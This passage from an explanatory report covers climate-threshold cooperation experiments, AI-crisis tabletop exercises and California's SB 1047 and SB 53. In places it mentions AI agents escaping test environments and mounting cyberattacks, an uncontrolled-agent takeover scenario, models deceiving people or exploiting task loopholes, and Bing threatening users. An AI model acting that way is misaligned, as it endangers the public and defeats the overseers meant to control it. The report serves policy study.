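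Some of what happened at NASA looks like rigidity. Managers insisted on official channels, and they treated a new kind of strike as the familiar turnaround issue. But the theory from Staw and his co-authors is about people who feel threatened, and Ham's team did not feel threatened by the foam. They did feel pressure on the launch schedule, which is the more likely cause if they became rigid. Roberto and colleagues describe nearly the opposite problem, in which people respond too weakly because they do not recognize the danger. Raising the alarm may prompt a complacent team to act, but if Staw and his co-authors are right, it may also make a frightened team less willing to take in anything new.

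## Experiments and simulated crises: how people decide when a danger is uncertain

Researchers can test how uncertainty affects decisions by telling some people exactly where a danger lies, telling others less, and comparing what the two groups do. Case studies don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun the event with better evidence. We can't find out, for example, whether NASA's managers would have acted if they had had clear pictures of Columbia's wing. Many of these experiments come from economists who study climate treaties. In the first one described here, the players bought poker chips and heard nothing about the climate, which makes it easier to apply the results to other dangers that several parties must pay to avoid.

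### A game with a catastrophic threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. A group could buy only 100 of the €0.10 chips, so reaching 150 meant buying some at €1. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding.

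Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150, and nine of them buy 15 chips each. If the tenth also buys 15, at a cost of €6, that player ends with €32.50. If the tenth buys none, the group has only 135 chips, everyone loses €15, and the tenth player ends with €22.75. So no player gains by buying none when the others buy 15 each. But if nobody else buys any chips, one player can't reach 150 alone and may as well buy none too. That outcome is just as stable, but everyone ends with only €16. The group only has to settle on the better of the two outcomes, which economists call a coordination problem.

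If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, the group is certain to be safe only at 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30. Buying one chip fewer now raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point instead of making disaster certain. That costs each player an expected €0.15, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. A player who skips an expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.20, but the ten players together lose €2, so the group would be better off if the player had bought it. If nine players buy all 20 chips and the tenth buys only the cheap ones, the tenth can expect €38 instead of €30. The others have the same incentive, and if everyone stops buying, they all end with €16. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player gains by holding back even though they would all be better off if everyone bought all their chips.

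Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game with ten groups in each. In versions where the threshold or the loss was unknown, a computerised wheel set the value after everyone had bought.

| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Position of the threshold (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
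| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one player had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, only four bought enough to have any chance of escaping. The highest chance among them was 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average against about 150, and pledged slightly more each, but they then bought half as many. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, 82% bought less. These players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. How seriously a group's members say they take an uncertain danger is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do about it.

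Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. A player who drops out of a group that is on course for 150 chips saves a net €5.25. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is nearly twice that, so the players had no reason to act differently than if they had known the exact loss. If the range of possible losses had started near zero, some might have gambled on a small loss and dropped out. The result therefore applies to people who agree that a disaster would be bad enough to be worth avoiding and are unsure only how bad, whereas arguments about AI are often about whether there would be a disaster at all.

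### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/R, so the chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one pays only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges of different widths, all centred on 150.

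| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance each. With 140 to 160, every group failed. A little extra uncertainty was enough to end cooperation, and it did so where the formula said it would. (The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and only the three middle rows are new evidence.)

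But the limit of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If the players had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, the formula would predict that a group could cooperate even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Similarly, a company that believed an extreme AI danger threatened its own survival would have a selfish reason to be careful, even if it had only a vague idea of where the danger began. The experiments give more reason for pessimism about dangers that would cost each company only moderately more than the precautions.

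Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can locate the threshold for dangerous climate change precisely enough, and recommend that countries create their own penalties. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stays out loses some of that trade wherever the natural threshold lies.

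From the results of the game, Barrett and Dannenberg also thought that countries might emit more than they had pledged for 2020 under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. But the European Union and China beat their goals, and the United States met its own with help from the pandemic. Governments may be more reluctant to break a promise than a student who plays once under a false name, because they have reputations and voters and meet again every year. The pledges still added up to much less than the accord's 2°C limit required, which resembles the game.

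### When nobody knows the odds

In both studies, the players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, so they faced risk in Knight's sense, not uncertainty. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also withheld these odds in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They put 180 students into groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

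Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, one of 52 balls, drawn at the end of the game, set the threshold. A student who did not know the purpose had spread the balls over the 13 values in another room, in any pattern he or she liked, so not even the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

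All ten groups with a known threshold raised at least €120. The groups with known odds raised €101 on average, and those with unknown odds raised €83. The totals also varied more as the players knew less, ranging from €26 to €118 in the groups with unknown odds.

In this game, players have less to lose the more they have already paid in, so a group that knew the odds would have done best to raise about €100 and accept a 54% chance of disaster. The groups with known odds came very close to that on average, so it made sense for them to raise less than the groups with a known threshold. They still raised far more than purely selfish players would have. The further drop to €83 is more interesting, but with only ten groups in each condition it could be chance.

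The researchers also found that when the threshold was uncertain, a group's first-round payments predicted its later contributions much better than its members' proposals did. The group that raised only €26 had started with €6, and the one that raised €118 had started with €14. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early payments reassure other players because they cost something. But some groups may just have had more generous members, who gave more in every round. The players' accounts give some support to the reassurance explanation. When the odds were unknown, 40% said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

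### Warnings that arrive halfway

In reality, people may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) added this possibility to the ten-round game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 players, from the University of Western Australia, had $40 each. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132.

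| What the group knew | Average raised | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly, throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240, throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156, from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132, from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning had no effect, but the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have improved the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42% to 61%, though that difference was not statistically significant.

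Even among the groups with a precise warning, most contributed too little to remove the danger. Removing it completely took $132, or $22 from each player over the whole game. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster that another $2 from each player would have removed. Only two groups in ten reached $132. People seem to treat the middle of a range as the target, and a company or regulator given a best estimate of where a danger begins could easily make the same mistake.

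A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than everyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in a larger follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Participants played online in groups of five for tokens worth £0.50 each. Some groups spent five rounds believing that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but only 28% of the groups given the wider range and 36% of those given the narrower one reached 150 tokens. About the same share of groups (28%) reached 150 tokens when they knew from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200.

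Time was part of the problem. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had raised less than 50 by halfway could no longer reach 150.

In the follow-up, only 64% of groups reached the threshold when it was known to be 150 tokens, which required players to give up three-quarters of their money on average, so certainty helps less when safety is expensive. When the threshold lay between 50 and 150, contributions were not significantly lower than when it was known to be 100. The harm from uncertainty therefore varies with the range of possible thresholds and the cost of safety, and the total collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg saw was an extreme case.

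### From poker chips to AI companies

These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers usually assigned information to groups at random, so the information itself is the likely reason the groups behaved differently. The groups with a known threshold in the Australian experiment were an exception, since the researchers tested them later. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how companies or governments would behave, because the players were students and online volunteers with a few tens of euros, dollars or pounds at stake, deciding for themselves and not for shareholders or voters.

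The games also make restraint look too easy in one respect, because crossing the threshold brings no prize in any of them, whereas an AI company that presses on while its rivals hold back may win the market. They make it look too hard in another, because the players could not sign a contract, pass a law or punish anyone who broke a pledge, as companies and governments can.

The biggest omission in these games for this subject is that players don't have to interpret evidence, because the experimenters tell them the range of possible thresholds and every player believes it. With AI, people disagree about whether a threshold exists and what the evidence for it means, and some of that evidence comes from companies that would have to pay for the precautions. To study how people handle such disputes, researchers have mostly used tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in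 a simulated crisis and discuss what to do.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND designed a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who act as the senior members of the US National Security Council. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe running a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

In the first half, somebody has attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't tell who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later. Investigators have now traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. Nobody knows what the agents are trying to do. (In 2025 this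 was pure speculation. AI agents have since escaped from test environments, though with nothing like these consequences.)

What the players wanted to do in the first half depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
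| AI agents outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the United States wrongly guessed that China was behind an attack by uncontrolled AI agents and moved forces towards Taiwan, it would alienate the country whose help it needed most.

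This problem differs from the one in the threshold games, where players knew what to do and only had to decide how much to pay. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players who did not know where the danger began contributed less, while players in Robot Insurgency said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive and more preventive action. One likely reason for the difference is that people had already died in the Robot Insurgency scenario, so inaction looked reckless. Another is that its players weren't spending their own money.

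The players did find some steps they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, but isolating a data centre also cuts off the hospitals and banks that use it. They complained that they had no estimate of the side effects of the emergency measures they wanted, and they were unsure which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively.

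In the second half, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, but they were still confused. They wanted to find out who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. The agents' involvement did not rule out China's, since a state could have released them.

The main finding, that players badly wanted to know who was responsible, is less informative than it looks, because RAND's team wrote the first half of the scenario around an attack with no known author and invited the players to discuss who was behind it. The conflict between the three responses is more useful because it points to a specific danger in acting on a guess. It also suggests setting up a private channel to the Chinese government in advance, which players in all four runs said would help in this kind of emergency.

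The players were also less senior than the roles they played. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

RAND has run another scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series more often. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, starting a pandemic. Players' responses again depended on how they judged the threat. For instance, they had to decide whether AI made existing biological dangers somewhat worse or changed them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which would be useful on either view.

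### European officials and a company they had backed

RAND Europe, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Montreal's Mila institute, ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that come closer to the everyday work of regulating AI (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the fictional government had publicly supported and funded the company that made it.

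The officials had no agreed definition of when such attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its risks, and the developer had an interest in playing those risks down.

In the exercise, the company that held the evidence and the ministers who had to judge it both stood to gain from a reassuring interpretation. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit that they had backed the wrong project and accept the economic and political damage. An independent testing body would deal with the company's bias, but it would not stop ministers from hoping for good news.

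In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's maker was now of little use, because the criminals could switch to the other model.

The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on triggers for declaring a crisis. Such a trigger resembles the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, except that people choose it and can make it as precise as they like. Agreeing on it beforehand could save a cabinet from arguing over definitions during a crisis. But a trigger such as "attacks that the model made possible" is only useful if somebody can tell whether the model made them possible, and in the exercise only the developer could. The officials therefore also wanted independent technical experts and regular information from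 developers. Shamir and colleagues note that public funding and government contracts would give a state some leverage to demand this information. The fictional government had already funded FlowGPT, so it could have asked for access before it paid.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The RAND exercises cover about a week of crisis, while the role-playing game Intelligence Rising covers a race over several years to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies, typically American and Chinese. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and what its AI researchers will work on, and it can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll also decides whether the system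 is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Government teams were usually slow and reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules when the companies were close to automating large parts of the economy. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other things. Company teams worked hard to persuade governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research.

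At the end of almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of delaying, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. In some games the players agreed to pause development earlier, which often led to a better outcome. However, agreements to slow down were rare, and when the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it was keeping to the agreement, usually at least one was not.

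Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. Slow government is therefore partly an assumption of the game, and its repeated appearance is weak evidence about real governments. The rules also set victory conditions for each team, and a team that waits in the last turn may lose to a rival. Players have less reason to wait than real decision-makers would, because they don't have to live with the consequences of an unsafe system.

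The records are also limited. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest, and dramatic endings tend to be easier to remember.

Even so, it is hard to dismiss that nobody delayed. Many of the players worked in AI or AI policy or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI more than most people. These players should have been especially likely to stop at the last moment for safety's sake. The most likely explanation is that by the final turn the teams were too close in the race, and trusted one another too little, for one of them to stop alone. They faced the same prisoners' dilemma as players in the threshold game, but with a prize for crossing first.

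### Adding a control group

Role-play can reveal problems that nobody had listed, such as three plausible responses that rule each other out, or a cabinet that can't judge a model without asking its developer. It cannot show what caused a group to decide as it did, because all the groups face much the same scenario and there is no contrasting case to compare. It also cannot show how often something would happen in reality.

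Researchers could combine the two methods by giving different groups different evidence about the same crisis. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs of Robot Insurgency in which the players can trace the attack quickly. If RAND chose at random which groups could do this, it could measure whether tracing the attack faster leads to better decisions or just to more confident ones. Finding enough players would be difficult. Hurlstone and colleagues had ten groups in each condition of their 2025 experiment, which was too few to confirm an improvement from 42% to 61%. Ten runs each of two versions of Robot Insurgency would need at least 200 players, four times as many as RAND recruited for the first four runs. Even that might be too few to detect a difference of that size.

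## California's AI bills: how much evidence a law should need

The players in the threshold games all believed what the experimenters told them about the danger, but legislators in California did not start out agreeing about the danger from AI. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. By September 2026 he was asking his officials how to bring back several of the measures he had vetoed.

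### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models. Its text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines the "critical harms" developers had to guard against. They include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight.

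Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation.

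SB 1047 asked developers to take reasonable care, the default standard in common law, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*. They would not have had to prove that a model was safe. A court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. An ambiguous test result would therefore neither have cleared a model for release nor blocked it. The developer would have had to decide whether to release it and be ready to defend that decision later. This is a sensible way to treat unclear evidence, but it leaves a company unsure in advance of what it may do.

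### What each side said the evidence showed

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). OpenAI argued that the bill would drive talent out of California, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*.

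After the veto, the bill's author, San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, notes the support of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited AI researchers. It also cites a survey in which 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Wiener added that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks.

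The two sides largely agreed that no AI model had caused mass casualties and that the models were improving fast. Lofgren treated the absence of harm as the evidence that mattered, while Wiener relied on the predictions of people who knew the technology. Neither kind of evidence was very strong. A technology that has only just become powerful will have no record of harm whether or not it is dangerous, and a survey of how worried researchers are does not show how likely the harm they fear is.

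### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict on large models, because it applied the same standards to even their most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the models in high-risk settings.

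Wiener complained that Newsom was accusing the bill of going both too far and not far enough, but a rule can do both if it burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones. A better reply to Newsom is that a law based on actual risk needs somebody who can measure that risk, and in 2024 nobody could do so reliably. The cost of training was a crude substitute, but a company could know it in advance.

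Newsom's point about size looked stronger after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and, by DeepSeek's account, had cost far less than $100 million to train. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

Newsom also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was asking for less than Lofgren. He accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. An analysis of where AI abilities are heading could justify a law before anyone is hurt. However, Newsom did not say what such an analysis would have to find, so nobody could tell when the evidence was good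 enough.

Newsom announced at the same time that he was working on the analysis with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had criticized the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

### The report Newsom commissioned

Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The result came out in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took a broader view of evidence than the bill's opponents had. They argue that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon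 explode, they write, to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. (That example is rather easy, because physicists have a well-tested theory of what a bomb will do, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for their models.)

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. Companies reported that their models were close to giving novices meaningful help with weapons, and models had deceived people or exploited loopholes in their tasks in more experiments. The researchers did not say whether this was now enough to justify a law like SB 1047, and took no position on any bill. They recommended measures that would produce more evidence, and used historical examples to support them.

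Their best-known example is tobacco. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain it was. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mild sentence on each packet. A 1998 legal settlement required the companies to pay the states an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

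The energy companies behaved similarly over climate change. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and thought that carbon dioxide in the air could realistically increase by 25% by 2000. The actual increase was about 14%. Later, ExxonMobil's scientists projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

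The third case is the internet, which was designed for a small group of people who trusted one another. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses well before 1988. That year, a graduate student's program, meant only to count the connected machines, spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove.

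Tobacco and oil companies withheld evidence that the public needed, so those cases support a duty to disclose. The internet case supports more than disclosure, because nobody was hiding the internet's weaknesses and publishing more about them would not have fixed its design. If AI resembles the early internet, California needed rules about how developers build and release their models, which Bommasani and colleagues did not recommend.

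Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they don't mean AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises. A bigger difference is that researchers could already measure the harm from smoking in the 1950s. Tobacco companies denied existing evidence, whereas an AI company that calls the evidence on loss of control inconclusive is, so far, correct.

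The tobacco, climate and internet cases also all involve warnings that proved right, unlike the warning about saccharin. In 1977, after the sweetener had caused bladder cancer in rats, Congress required a warning on every product that contained it. Researchers later showed that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not apply to people. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000, so even a mild rule that only required information took 23 years to undo.

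### From the report to SB 53

Bommasani and colleagues recommend transparency because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and publish little of what they know. In 2024 the major developers scored an average of 31% on an index of openness for what they disclosed about reducing risks, and 15% for what they disclosed about the effects of their models once in use. Since a company's own account may be selective, Bommasani and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to check it, an approach they call "trust but verify".

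Whistleblowers are one such check, but Bommasani and colleagues noted that the usual protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reveals the breach may not be protected.

Incident reports are meant to reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it later, because collecting too many reports can make the important ones hard to find. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

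Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and in July 2025 he expanded it to follow these recommendations. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the expansion. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The report's advice | SB 53 (signed) |
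|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Make safety practices public | Developer publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk | None | No ban |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Independent testing, with legal protection for testers | Developer says how far it used outside testers |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours if the risk of critical harm has demonstrably risen | Start narrow, then widen | Report within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophe |
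| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors who work on risk | Consider contractors, and risks that break no law | Employees whose job is to manage serious risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | None | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 partly closes the gap in whistleblower protection. A large developer that breaks its own published safety plan now breaks the law, so an employee in a covered role can report it. But the developer decides what the plan says. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

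The law's full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the most serious violations of SB 1047 could have brought a penalty of $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The new law also uses the old bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to identify models, even though Newsom had objected to judging models by size. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller developers' models might become catastrophically dangerous and that it might then need another law. Newsom's change of mind is easier to defend because a badly placed threshold does less harm when it only determines who has to publish documents.

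Critics thought the compromise had gone too far. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. A second investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), found that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify for protection. For instance, someone who trains models and discovers a danger by chance has only the state's general protection for reporting lawbreaking.

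### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety plans and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are confidential, as are incident reports.

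That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other organisations. SB 53 might not require developers to report such an escape if nobody was hurt, even though a law about losing control of AI might be expected to cover it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that developers generally have to report an incident only if it involves a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law makes one exception, for a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 could have required a report if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the danger.

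The narrow definition follows the report's advice and leaves out near misses. Such a rule would have excluded every loss of foam before Columbia's last flight, because none had injured anyone.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create standards and a public register for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws do not require companies to use the auditors, despite the article's headline. On 18 September he went further and ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety plans, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and reports of incidents like the summer's escapes. SB 1047 had contained versions of nearly all these measures. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and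 emergency powers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

The escapes and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher created the pressure for that order. The confidential reports may also have influenced officials, but outsiders cannot know.

### How high the standard of proof should be

In a February 2025 paper, written before the report and SB 53, Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from obtaining it, because evidence about AI accumulates unevenly. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Researchers study effects that are easy to measure, such as openly prejudiced statements, more than subtle ones. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence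 until they happen. And much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. A government that acts only on what researchers have already established will therefore tend to keep overlooking the same kinds of danger.

Casper and colleagues also think that "we need more evidence" is often a delaying tactic. They quote three statements that call for waiting and ask the reader to guess who made each one. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the Lofgren letter. The statements are hard to tell apart, but someone who sincerely finds the evidence weak would use the same words as someone paid to say so. The resemblance can't show that the speakers are wrong, though it is a good reason to ask who they are and what they stand to lose.

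The argument for waiting for more evidence is stronger here than it was when tobacco companies made it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the danger from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to wait until they understand the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and other software. If nobody knows what a danger consists of, a law against it may burden the wrong companies and fail to prevent it. The law may also be hard to repeal, because officials, auditors and large companies that have already paid to comply have reasons to keep it.

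Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors set out a moderate version in 2024, before the California report. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. The standard therefore rises with how much a rule commits everyone to. Bommasani and a partly overlapping group developed the position in a 2025 article in *Science*, arguing that evidence should shape AI policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. (Casper and colleagues point out that five of the authors in 2024, including Li, had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should know this, but it doesn't affect the logic.)

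Casper and colleagues propose something similar. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these impose little burden and produce the missing information.

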